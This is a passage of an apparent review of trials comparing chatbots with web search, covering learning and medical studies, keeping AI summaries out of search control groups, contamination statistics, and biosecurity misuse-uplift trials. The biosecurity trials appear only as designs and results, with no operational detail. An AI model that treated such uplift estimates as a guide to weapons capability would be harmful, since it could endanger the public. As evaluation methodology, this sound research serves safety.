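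*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, an ordinary substitution trial in which 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to learn how to plant a vegetable garden and then wrote advice for an imaginary friend. They could use their tool as much as they liked (Melumad, 2025, *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*). Across the experiments, people who learned from AI summaries spent less time learning, reported learning fewer new things, and wrote shorter advice. Their texts were also more similar to one another.

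In the second experiment, 1,979 people could type only one query, and all received the same prepared information whatever they typed, either as a set of links to websites or as a summary in the style of ChatGPT. A third experiment kept the company and the website constant by comparing Google's ordinary links with its AI Overview, the AI-written answer that Google can show with its search results. Melumad and Yun found the predicted differences under these tighter conditions too, even when the summaries came with live web links.

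Holding the facts constant changes the question. Suppose that what people learn depends on the format of the information and on which facts it contains. The full effect of using a chatbot instead of search can then be split into two parts:

full effect = effect of the format, with the chatbot's facts in both groups + effect of the chatbot's facts, with links in both groups

The second experiment estimates the effect of the format without the effect of different facts, which is what a psychologist needs to test whether summaries discourage thought. A student choosing between ChatGPT and Google needs the full effect, which could have the opposite sign. If the format lowers her test score by 4 points but the chatbot raises it by 6 by finding better information than she would have, she scores 2 points higher with the chatbot. An error like the one about cargo space would make the full effect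 less favorable to the chatbot. Limiting people to one query also prevented follow-up questions, which are much of the reason to use a chatbot.

The match also covers only the facts people were offered, not the facts they read. People given a list of links have to decide which to open and how long to stay, so they could miss points that the summary included or pick up details that it left out. In Melumad and Yun's theory, this activity is what makes search instructive, so they could not remove it without removing the cause they wanted to study.

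Blind ratings support the claim that the advice was worse. infoDOCKET (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,501 people who did not know where the advice came from found it less helpful, informative and trustworthy when the writer had learned from AI. But worse advice doesn't necessarily mean that the writer had learned less. Hedrih notes that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of what they wrote. Someone who has just got a decent answer in a minute may see little point in writing a long one for an imaginary friend. A closed-book test with a reward for correct answers would show whether the AI users knew less or just made less effort.

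### Debated topics and politics

In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) predicted from Melumad and Yun's result that chatbot users would also learn less about public debates. They assigned 194 people to a search engine or a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini and gave each person one of four topics, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Participants listed arguments on both sides before and after using the tool, then explained their own position in a few sentences.

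The prediction failed. Chatbot users added an average of 2.77 new arguments, compared with 2.58 for search users. Their explanations scored 2.82 out of 4 for critical reasoning, compared with 2.85 for search users. Neither difference was statistically significant. Chatbot users also spent longer with their tool, about 8 minutes compared with 5.5 minutes for search users, perhaps because they found the chatbot more engaging or because its answers were long.

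This result does not prove that the tools are equally good, because the researchers planned a sample large enough to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation and could easily have missed a smaller one. Calculated from the averages and standard errors, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in new arguments runs from roughly 0.4 fewer with the chatbot to 0.8 more. Melumad and Yun's much larger samples could reveal effects too small to detect in this trial. The choice of topics may also have limited the difference, since most people already know the usual arguments about school uniforms and, according to the logs, both tools covered the topics well.

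A larger study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau et al., 2025), reports randomized trials with 2,858 people in total. Participants learned about political issues either by talking to an AI model or by searching the internet. The two methods were equally effective at strengthening belief in true statements and weakening belief in false ones. Because the control group searched freely, the groups differed in the facts they saw as well as the format. This suits the study's purpose of finding out whether voters who switch from search engines to chatbots will be worse informed. However, the study measured the accuracy of people's beliefs, and someone can correctly mark a statement as true without being able to explain it.

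### Medical advice and people's usual sources

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) used a usual-practice design. They gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and what the patient should do. Some participants had help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use any source they chose.

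When the researchers gave the same cases directly to the models, the models identified relevant conditions in an average of 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used those models identified relevant conditions in under 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in under 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The models' own scores show that they had the knowledge and that the problem arose in their interaction with users. The comparison with the control group shows that giving people these chatbots would not have improved on what they were already doing. The trial cannot establish how chatbots compare with web search in particular, because people in the control group chose their own sources. The three models are also old now, so the results are weak evidence of what people could achieve with current ones.

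"Usual sources" may also include chatbots. *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* cites a survey of 2,002 American adults in which about a third had used language models for health questions. Of that third, 62% usually went to a search engine first, and 14%, or about 5% of everyone surveyed, went to a language model first. A control group of these people would mostly search, but some would use the kind of tool that the trial was testing. That is acceptable in a usual-practice design, but researchers who want a comparison with search have to prevent it, which has become harder now that search results include AI-generated answers.

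### Why the results differ in sign

Whether saved effort counts as a benefit depends on the outcome being measured. Someone choosing a car gains from reading fewer web pages as long as the choice is right, but a student who must later write without help may need to read those pages to learn the material. A trial that measures speed and correct decisions will therefore tend to favor the chatbot, while one that measures what people can explain unaided will tend to favor search.

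The rules about time affect the result as well, because they determine whether a fast tool gets credit for being fast.

| Experiment | Time with the tool | AI group compared with search group |
|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Free; about half as long with AI | Equally accurate on ordinary choices, much less accurate on the hard one |
| Melumad and Yun | Free in the first experiment; shorter with AI | Fewer new things learned, less original advice |
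| Yu and Karatoprak Ersen | Free; about 45% longer with AI | No significant difference |
| Stadler and colleagues | Fixed at 20 minutes | Weaker justifications |
| Yang and colleagues | Fixed at 40 minutes | No significant difference on either test |

When people are free to stop, a chatbot user who learns less may only have studied for less time. Adjusting the analysis for time spent does not solve this, because the tool affects how long people study, and those who stop early may differ from those who continue. Fixing the time rules out that explanation, and Stadler and colleagues still found a deficit. But their result applies to students who are made to continue for 20 minutes, and outside a trial a ChatGPT user might stop after five and spend the other 15 on another subject. It is best to fix the time if the trial is about how much people learn per minute, and to leave it free and report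 it as an outcome if the trial is about how people will use the tool.

The timing of the test could also reverse the measured effect. People can often answer questions just after reading a clear summary, but this is weak evidence of what they will remember a month later. Of these experiments, only Yang and colleagues' included a later test.

Finally, people given a chatbot may see better or worse facts than they would have found themselves. Spatharioti and colleagues' AI group did much worse on one task because the tool was wrong. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's two groups had access to much the same arguments and did about equally well. A trial might likewise favor the chatbot if search results on the subject are poor or the participants are poor at searching.

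### What search makes equal and what it leaves unequal

A search engine is a much stronger control than the unused typesetting editor in Noy and Zhang's experiment. Both groups have a working tool and a reason to use it, so the control group is less likely to feel disadvantaged. Both can also look up facts they don't know, so the measured effect of the chatbot no longer includes the benefit of simply having a source of information.

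Even access to information is only roughly equal. The ChatGPT version Stadler and colleagues used drew on fixed training data, while the Google group could read web pages published that week. But a chatbot can combine facts that don't appear together on any single page.

In nearly all of these trials, the chatbot and web search groups differ in the effort required and the opportunity for conversation. Those differences should remain if the aim is to predict the effects of adopting a chatbot. Spatharioti and colleagues removed conversation, as did Melumad and Yun in their single-query experiment. This made their results easier to explain, but both teams tested a form of chatbot that people seldom use.

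The effects of novelty and familiarity depend on when a trial is run. Students in 2023 had used Google for years, but Stadler and colleagues could not assume that they had ever used ChatGPT, so they began each session by having the chatbot introduce itself and explain how to use it. Inexperience may have worsened the ChatGPT group's results, and curiosity may have improved them. Even in Spatharioti and colleagues' short experiment, people seemed to learn as they used the AI tool. They began to put more of the problem into each query, mostly between the first choice and the third, so a trial that ended after one choice would have missed this change.

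Researchers can reduce this difference by giving both groups a practice session. They can also ask participants about earlier chatbot use before assigning them to groups, then compare the effect among newcomers with the effect among regular users. If the tool helps only regular users, a trial made up mostly of newcomers will underestimate its effect on people who are used to it.

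## Keeping AI out of the search group

In the spring of 2023, the students Stadler and colleagues assigned to Google got a list of links. The same search today often returns an AI-written answer above the links. Unless researchers keep these answers out, people in the search group will use AI without looking for it, and the trial will compare one kind of AI assistance with another.

### How AI reaches people who are only searching

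AI gets into a search group through summaries on results pages, web pages written with AI, and participants' own chatbot accounts.

AI summaries are the hardest to avoid because they appear without being requested. Published estimates of how often Google shows an AI Overview range from 14% to 87% of searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview* (2026) puts the share at about 18% for a panel of users whose results pages the researchers collected in April 2025. In January and February 2026, Agarwal and Sen recorded 68,089 searches by Americans for an experiment, and roughly 41% produced AI Overviews, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. By July 2026, two tracking firms put the share at about 43% and 48%, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026).

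Some marketing sources give higher figures. Xponent21's *Google AI Overviews Surpass 70% of Searches* (2026) cites 70% of personalized American results and 56% of non-personalized ones. EMARKETER's *Post-purchase searches top Google AI Overview rates across the funnel* cites 86.7%, but only for commercial searches.

Much of this disagreement comes from the kind of search. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got an AI Overview for only 13.7%. The share was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest, so only about 1 in 13 of the trending searches was a question. Among trial participants researching a problem, that proportion is probably much higher. Even at 41% per search, someone who makes five searches has about a 93% chance of seeing at least one summary, if the searches are independent.

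The summaries also change how people search. When Agarwal and Sen hid them from some participants, clicks on ordinary results, in searches that would have shown a summary, rose from 0.37 to 0.62 per search. Participants in a search group who see summaries therefore read fewer web pages, which matters a lot in a trial about learning.

Web pages written with AI are a less visible problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warned in August 2025 that parts of the internet already looked different than in 2023, because AI was being built into search engines and people were using it to write online content. Neither participants nor researchers can reliably tell which pages were written with AI.

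Finally, participants can open a chatbot themselves, as some of Noy and Zhang's control group did. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected cheating to be a particular problem with an internet-only control group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives the example of participants who use AI "after hours" in a multi-day trial. Participants may also get AI advice secondhand from friends in the AI group. In *More than a Judge* (2026), a study of AI feedback for people who test software, many participants reported in questionnaires that they had used outside AI tools, although most used them for only part of the work.

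Researchers often pay bonuses for good results so that participants try as hard as they would in real life, but this also gives the control group a reason to cheat by using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* adds that some people break the rules only because they are careless or because nobody explained the rules clearly.

### Safeguards and their gaps

The safeguards below block different routes to AI and are listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Logs and exit surveys come last because they measure AI use but don't prevent it.

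| Safeguard | What it keeps out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Chatbot use by people who follow rules | Summaries that appear unasked; deliberate cheating |
| Google's "Web" results tab | AI summaries on Google | Chatbots; searches outside the tab; AI-written pages |
| Browser extension | AI summaries, and chatbot sites if it blocks them | Other browsers and devices; AI-written pages |
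| Study-owned device with network blocks | Known chatbot sites on that device | Phones; use at home; summaries on permitted search sites |
| Logs and exit surveys | Nothing directly | Activity on other devices; use that people hide or don't notice |

Instructions not to use AI work best under supervision. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 students at Middlebury College spent up to 35 minutes learning about a technical topic and writing an essay, with or without permission to use AI. Staff read the ban aloud to the control group, and students also saw it on their screens. They had to put their phones away, and two proctors in each room noted violations on a seating chart. The researchers report near-zero AI use in the control group.

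That figure may not include AI summaries. The control group had Google open in a browser tab and answered an exit survey question about tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A student who had read a summary above the search results might well have answered no. Researchers should therefore tell participants whether summaries count as AI and what to do when one appears.

The "Web" tab on Google's results page shows only links, so it removes the AI summaries at no cost. Participants have to choose it for every search unless staff set the browser to open it automatically. It also removes some useful non-AI features, which could make searching slightly harder than people are used to.

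A browser extension can do the same job without relying on participants to remember. Agarwal and Sen's extension hid AI Overviews for 374 people during two weeks of ordinary browsing. According to PPC Land, participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. Without that second requirement, they could easily get around the extension by using another browser. Xu and colleagues found that Google periodically changes the code of its results page, so they had to identify summaries by looking for the AI Overview icon. An extension that depends on that code could stop working halfway through a trial without anybody noticing, so researchers should test it every day.

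Study-owned devices let researchers control the whole computer. Practitioners suggested restricted Chromebooks and network-level blocking to Paskov and colleagues, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends devices with monitoring tools or other controls. A network block can't remove Google's summaries without also removing search, because Google serves both from the same site. Researchers who want to exclude both chatbots and summaries therefore need a network block plus the "Web" tab or an extension. Supervising participants in a room can stop them from using their phones, but only during the session.

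None of these methods removes AI-written pages. Researchers could limit the control group to old pages, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites the AI company Anthropic for a control condition that allowed "2023 level online resources". But this limit also removes recent information written by people, which would give the AI group an advantage on any task that depends on it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cautions that such a control is not straightforward to simulate.

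Because no block keeps out all AI, researchers also need to measure how much AI the control group used. Logs record which sites people visited on the study's device. Exit surveys can cover other devices, if people answer honestly. Practitioners suggested to Paskov and colleagues an "amnesty" period in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. This should work better if participants know they can confess and still keep their bonus. It can't reveal AI use that participants didn't notice. In a February 2026 survey by Pew Research Center, 60% of American adults said they read AI summaries in search results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they did.

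Contractor and Reyes also ran an AI-text detector on the essays, and it flagged 12.8% of the control group's text. They attribute this to a mixture of hidden AI use, false alarms and students whose own style resembles AI writing. They cite research in which this detector made almost no errors, so false alarms may not explain the whole 12.8%.

### What contamination does to the result

Suppose a share c of the control group uses the AI being tested, everybody in the AI group uses it, and the AI helps everybody equally. The control group's average then moves toward the AI group's average:

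observed effect = (1 − c) × true effect

In the company from the earlier examples, 70% of analysts solve a problem with the new model and 55% with web search. If 20% of the search arm secretly uses the new model, 58% of that arm will succeed (0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 70%). The trial will show a gain of 12 points instead of 15.

The number of participants needed to detect an effect is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ (effect)², so a contamination rate of c multiplies it by 1 ÷ (1 − c)². At 20% contamination, a trial needs about 56% more people (1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.56), which would raise 160 analysts in each group to 250.

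| Control participants using AI | Observed gain | Sample needed, relative to no contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.3 points | 1.11 times |
| 10% | 13.5 points | 1.23 times |
| 20% | 12.0 points | 1.56 times |
| 30% | 10.5 points | 2.04 times |
| 50% | 7.5 points | 4.00 times |

Researchers can use this to decide how much to spend on blocking. If contamination fell from 20% to 5%, each group would need about 70 fewer analysts, so an extension that achieves this is worth having if it costs less than recruiting and paying those analysts.

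### Correcting for people who broke the rules

Excluding control participants who used AI can introduce a new bias, though some practitioners recommended it to Paskov and colleagues. The people who cheat are often the ones who are stuck. If researchers remove them from the control group, the groups are no longer comparable, because researchers can't identify and remove the people in the AI group who would have cheated if assigned to search.

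Suppose that the 20% of analysts who would cheat are weak searchers. Only 35% of them succeed with search, but 65% succeed with the new model. Among the other analysts, 60% succeed with search and 71.25% with the model. The averages are still 55% and 70%, so the true effect is 15 points. With cheating, 61% of the control group succeeds, and the measured gain is 9 points. Dropping the cheaters from the control group lowers its success rate to 60%, and the measured gain becomes 10 points.

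The standard approach, intention to treat, is to analyze people in the groups they were assigned to, whatever they did afterwards, so that the groups remain comparable. The result is the effect of offering AI rather than of using it, and it is reduced if people in the search group cheated by using AI.

Researchers can then estimate the effect of use by dividing by the difference in use between the groups:

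effect of use = effect of assignment ÷ (share using AI in the AI group − share using AI in the control group)

Contractor and Reyes made this kind of correction. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test taken without it right after the study period. Only about two thirds of them had used the ChatGPT account the researchers provided, so the difference in use was 67.3 points. Dividing 6.7 by 0.673 gives 10.0 points as the effect of use. The correction doesn't make the evidence stronger, because the uncertainty grows along with the estimate. The p-value was 0.034 before the correction and 0.036 after it.

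The corrected figure depends on assignment affecting the outcome only through AI use. If hearing about the ban discouraged control students, the correction would have magnified that effect too. The figure also depends on there being no students who would use AI only when told not to, and on researchers measuring use correctly. According to the students' own reports, the difference in use was 59.9 points, which would make the effect 11.2 points instead of 10.0.

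Even if all of this holds, the estimate applies only to people whose AI use depended on their assignment. In the example with the weak searchers, dividing 9 points by 0.8 gives 11.25 points, which is the correct effect for the analysts who followed the rules. The average effect for all the analysts is higher, at 15 points, because the cheaters gain more from AI. The correction recovers this average only if AI helps cheaters and rule-followers equally.

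The correction also treats AI use as all or nothing. Someone who read one AI summary during an hour of searching got much less help than someone who had a chatbot write the whole answer. Counting both as users makes the correction too large, and ignoring the summary makes it too small. If everyone in both groups sees some AI, the formula divides by zero. Researchers can't rely on this correction for AI summaries, so they need to block the summaries or accept them as part of the comparator.

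### When people refuse to work without AI

Blocking AI requires people to agree to work without it, and some no longer will. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran into this problem with software developers. Its first trial, by Becker and colleagues, used data from February to June 2025. According to Fortune, it involved 16 experienced developers, who expected AI to speed them up. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

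METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of whom had been in the first. The developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Among the returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the new developers, tasks took 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

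Both intervals are consistent with no effect, but METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than estimated. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

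Suppose AI cuts the time a developer needs by 60% on a third of her tasks and makes no difference on the rest, so that the average saving is 20%. If she holds back half of the tasks on which AI helps, tasks of that kind will make up only a fifth of what she submits, and the average saving in the trial will be 12%. This happens even if the random draw is fair and nobody cheats, because the tasks in the trial are no longer typical of her work.

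Contamination and refusal can therefore both make AI look less useful than it is, but a stricter ban reduces contamination while giving people more reason not to take part. METR is considering short, intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers don't choose themselves. Fixed tasks would prevent developers from withholding tasks that suit AI, although they could still decline to join. METR also considered assigning each developer to one condition for the whole trial. It expects this to help with task selection but to worsen refusals and make the trial less reliable at detecting effects.

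### A clean comparator or a realistic one

Paskov and colleagues describe a general conflict between realism and control. In natural settings people share advice and use whatever tools they like, which makes the effect of AI hard to identify. Tight controls let researchers identify the effect, but the conditions may not resemble real use. The conflict is unusually direct in a search arm, because hiding AI summaries removes something most searchers now encounter.

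For a decision about adoption, the comparator should reflect current practice, which now includes the summaries. If 59% of the analysts would succeed using today's Google, the new model's gain is 11 points, and the 15-point gain over link-only search overstates what the company would get. The practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues similarly warned that outdated baselines can lead to comparisons with conditions that no longer exist.

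But a comparator that changes as the usual tools improve can hide progress. One practitioner called this a "boiling frog" problem. If each year's new model adds 5 points to what people could do with the previous year's usual tools, four annual trials would each show a 5-point gain, although people could do 20 points better than at the start. An AI-free search arm would show the full gain because it provides a fixed reference point.

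The clean search baseline is only approximately fixed, because people change too. A practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that if researchers repeated a study six months later, the same participants would perform differently because they would know AI better. They may also get out of practice at searching through links. The gain over clean search would then grow partly because people had become worse at searching.

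Most trials that compare a chatbot with search should probably block chatbots in the search arm and make a deliberate choice about whether to show AI summaries. A trial about how people learn from links should hide the summaries, while a trial about whether to buy a chatbot should leave them in and save each results page so that readers can see how much AI the control group got. With enough participants, researchers can run both versions of the search arm and measure the effect of the summaries directly. In either case, they should report the dates and whether summaries were visible. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also asks researchers to report what they did to prevent rule-breaking and suggests that they describe notable violations and their possible effects on the results.

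## Misuse trials that use internet search as the baseline

Misuse trials estimate how much a chatbot would help someone plan or carry out an attack. Researchers can't let anyone attempt a real attack, so they ask people without expert training to write plans, answer test questions or do harmless laboratory work. The control group normally has internet access but no AI. Trials with this baseline have reported results ranging from no detectable gain to a fourfold gain, so the baseline alone can't explain the differences.

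### Why both groups have the internet

These trials are meant to measure marginal risk, so the control group gets the web search, scientific papers and instructional videos that an attacker already has. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) likewise measures material uplift for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons against public research and tools such as standard internet search. Meta's safety policy, which the paper quotes, also includes existing AI in the baseline.

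Most of these trials use the addition design, in which the AI group also has internet access, because an attacker with a chatbot could still use Google. If the AI group had only the chatbot, participants could not use search to catch its mistakes, and the trial might underestimate the risk.

### Early trials and Anthropic's two ratios

The first trials found little effect from adding a language model to internet access. In 2024 the research organization RAND published a study in which 15 small teams played attackers planning a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. According to Gupta and colleagues, the viability of the plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64), and the models dated from the summer of 2023. A p-value of 0.64 means that if AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. With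 only 15 teams, RAND could easily have missed a real effect.

OpenAI's 2024 study tested GPT-4 with web access in 100 participants, half of them experts and half students. It found at most a mild gain, which was not statistically significant after correction for testing many outcomes. Gupta and colleagues list the study as a randomized trial in their summary table, but they write in the text that OpenAI's evaluation had no control group. OpenAI's own report is the place to check the design before relying on the result.

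In 2025, Anthropic reported larger effects in a trial on planning to acquire biological weapons, with 8 to 10 people per group. Participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those using the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, as Zhang, Knight and colleagues note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026).

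A shared baseline also makes it possible to compare the two models with each other. If both ratios use the same control group, its average cancels out:

μ(Opus 4) ÷ μ(Sonnet 4) = 2.53 ÷ 1.70 = 1.49

People with Opus 4 would then have scored about 49% higher than people with Sonnet 4. Dividing the two ratios also cancels any chance error in the control group's score. If the control group happened to score a fifth below its true average, both ratios would be 25% too high, but the result would still be 1.49. If each model had its own control group, the two groups' chance errors would differ and would not cancel.

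Chance differences between the two AI groups could still affect the comparison considerably, because each group had 8 to 10 people. Gupta and colleagues' table gives no confidence intervals. As an illustration, if each AI group's average had a standard error of 20% of its value, the 95% interval for the ratio of 1.49 would run from about 0.9 to 2.6. The gap between the models in percentage points also depends on the control group's score, which the ratios don't give. The gap would be 17 points if the control group scored 20%, and 25 points if it scored 30%.

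### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Experts may find a written plan convincing even if its author could never carry it out, so a few researchers have moved their trials into laboratories. Gupta and colleagues list two such studies from 2025, with 8 and 10 participants, too small to support more than a few firm conclusions. The UK's AI Security Institute also reports on laboratory work in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, cite that report among studies that were rare, very small or short.

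Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Between June and August 2025, participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone, without being taught the techniques, on five tasks that together imitated the process of making a virus, using non-hazardous substitutes. 77 participants had AI and the internet, and 76 had only the internet.

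All participants took a four-hour course in using language models before being randomly assigned to groups, so the groups had the same training and nobody's attention during the course could depend on knowing their group. The result therefore applies to novices with some instruction in AI. A possible drawback is that the course showed control participants what they would miss by not having a language model.

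Active Site gave participants laptops and phones for the sessions, and blocked AI websites and AI search summaries on the control group's devices and network. Control participants could read discussion forums but not post, because a stranger's answers could have substituted for the chatbot's. The filters also blocked email and messaging, and the two groups worked in separate spaces. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 control participants reported using AI, in no more than a quarter of their sessions. That is too little AI use to hide a large effect, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

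The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Participants gained access to newer models during the trial, including GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. The trial therefore measured the effect of a changing set of models, although most sessions were over before these two were added.

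Participants knew whether they had AI, but the people who assessed their work did not. Two coordinators collected samples under code names, and the team mixed samples from both groups before testing them.

### Far fewer successes than planned

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) succeeded on all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). One more success in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 0.99, and one fewer would have lowered it to 0.59. The p-value was 0.759. Hong and colleagues had planned a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement with AI, so a p-value above 0.5 is normal when the AI group does slightly worse.

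The researchers had expected far more people to succeed. The table compares the success rates they assumed when planning the trial with the observed rates. The observed rates for cloning and virus production were calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

| Outcome | Planned, internet | Planned, AI | Observed, internet | Observed, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
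| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

In a companion survey, experts and experienced forecasters also overestimated how many participants would succeed, predicting that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would complete all three.

The trial ruled out the effect it was designed to find if that effect is expressed as a difference in success rates, but not if it is expressed as a ratio. The plan assumed that AI would raise the success rate by 21.6 percentage points, a ratio of 2.15. The interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points worse with AI to 6.9 points better, which excludes a gain that large. But the ratio could be as high as 2.62, so the trial did not rule out a doubling. These results are consistent because doubling a rate of 6.6% adds only 6.6 points. The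 models did not enable a large share of novices to complete the full sequence within eight weeks, but they could still have doubled the small share who did.

The best result for AI was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the control group (p = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). This comparison is less reliable because attendance came after randomization, and the AI may have affected who kept coming. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, so the p-value of 0.025 is only modest evidence.

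### What the pooled estimate adds

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues ran an unplanned analysis that combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model. The model accounts for differences in participants' skill and task difficulty. It also moves each task's estimated effect toward the average, especially for tasks with few successes, which provide little evidence of their own. The researchers estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

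The ratio of 1.42 is a prediction for a similar task outside the trial. For the three core tasks together, the same statistical model estimates a ratio of 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate is above 1 because the AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and the model applies some of that evidence to the core sequence. This is reasonable if AI helps with all the tasks in roughly the same way. The cloning task gives reason to doubt that assumption, since the language models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

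Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed the step. These 21 results depend on one another, because anyone who completes the fourth step of a task has necessarily completed the first three. In the statistical model, the probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task. AI probably helped people start and make progress, even though it didn't lead more of them to finish the sequence.

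### Beliefs that moved in opposite directions

The researchers asked participants in the AI group how much the AI had helped, and those in the control group how much it would have helped. Between week 2 and week 8, the AI group's opinion of the AI fell and the control group's rose. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the AI group's disappointment to the AI rather than to the difficulty of the work. Both groups most often named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

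The control participants therefore did not share the AI group's beliefs, even though they had a useful tool of their own. By the end, they thought more highly of the AI than the people who had it did. If that had discouraged them, the trial would have overstated the benefit of AI, but the similar effort ratings are evidence against this. The first survey took place in the fifth session, after everybody knew their group, so it can't show what participants believed before random assignment.

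### A fourfold gain on test questions

Also in February 2026, Zhang and colleagues from the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio reported a much larger effect. They gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The control group could search the web through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries. According to the paper, people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

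The paper labels the interval around its 4.16 figure an odds-ratio interval, and the accuracies fit that label. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. At 5% accuracy the odds are 1 to 19, and multiplying them by 4.16 gives an accuracy of 18%. Multiplying accuracy itself by 4.16 would give 21%. The risk ratio, meaning the second accuracy divided by the first, was therefore about 3.5, which is the figure to compare with Active Site's 1.42.

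Most of the evidence comes from ten participants without science backgrounds, who worked through six of the eight problem sets over two months. They made roughly 390 attempts, judging by the numbers of problems and participants. Another 47 participants, who had science backgrounds and could program, did the longer computing tasks, typically one each. The novices' many answers can show quite precisely how much AI helped those ten people, but they are weaker evidence about novices in general. Some participants also had experience in testing language models or writing prompts, which many novices would lack.

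The 47 programmers were assigned at random, but the other ten alternated between AI and no AI from one problem to the next. Alternation makes differences in ability matter less, because each person is compared with herself. But participants could predict which condition came next, which gave them a chance to save hard problems for their turns with AI. This was limited by a rule that they pick their next problem, from a shared spreadsheet, in whichever set had the fewest completed problems. They might also have put less effort into a problem without AI if they expected to have it back on the next one. On one of the six sets, only one person attempted each problem, so the AI and control scores came from different problems.

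The stopping rules may also have widened the gap. Participants could end a problem early if they felt they had made no progress since the last half-hourly checkpoint. Most participants on the written problems were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. The researchers reasonably point out that these staff had little incentive to cheat, but they also had much less incentive than a determined attacker to keep searching for an hour without AI.

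Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants' expectations could have biased the results, and say they couldn't blind participants because "no placebo for LLM treatment exists". No inert tool could pass for a working chatbot through hours of hard questions, but researchers can still use an imperfect imitation to make the groups' expectations more alike, or at least measure those expectations.

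### What can explain the gap between the two studies

The search baseline, the AI models and the lack of a placebo can't account for the gap between 1.42 and 3.5, because the studies were alike in all three. Both control groups had ordinary web search with AI summaries removed, and both AI groups used models from the same period, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Active Site's participants also had four hours of training and no safety classifiers, but those differences should have made AI more useful to them.

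Chance probably explains only part of the difference between the two estimates. The published intervals are 0.74 to 2.62 for a risk ratio and 2.63 to 6.87 for an odds ratio. With control accuracy at 5%, Zhang and colleagues' interval becomes roughly 2.4 to 5.3 as a risk ratio, so the two overlap slightly. The estimates are still further apart than chance would usually produce.

The alternating assignment is probably not the main cause either, because the randomly assigned programmers also did much better with AI on two of their three shorter tasks. On one of these, the average score was 0.78 with AI and 0.17 without it. Nobody in either group scored on the third task.

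The more likely explanation is that the tasks differed. A chatbot can supply the complete answer to a test question, and on most of the problem sets that allowed a comparison, the best models scored higher alone than people did using them. In the laboratory, participants had to carry out the advice by hand.

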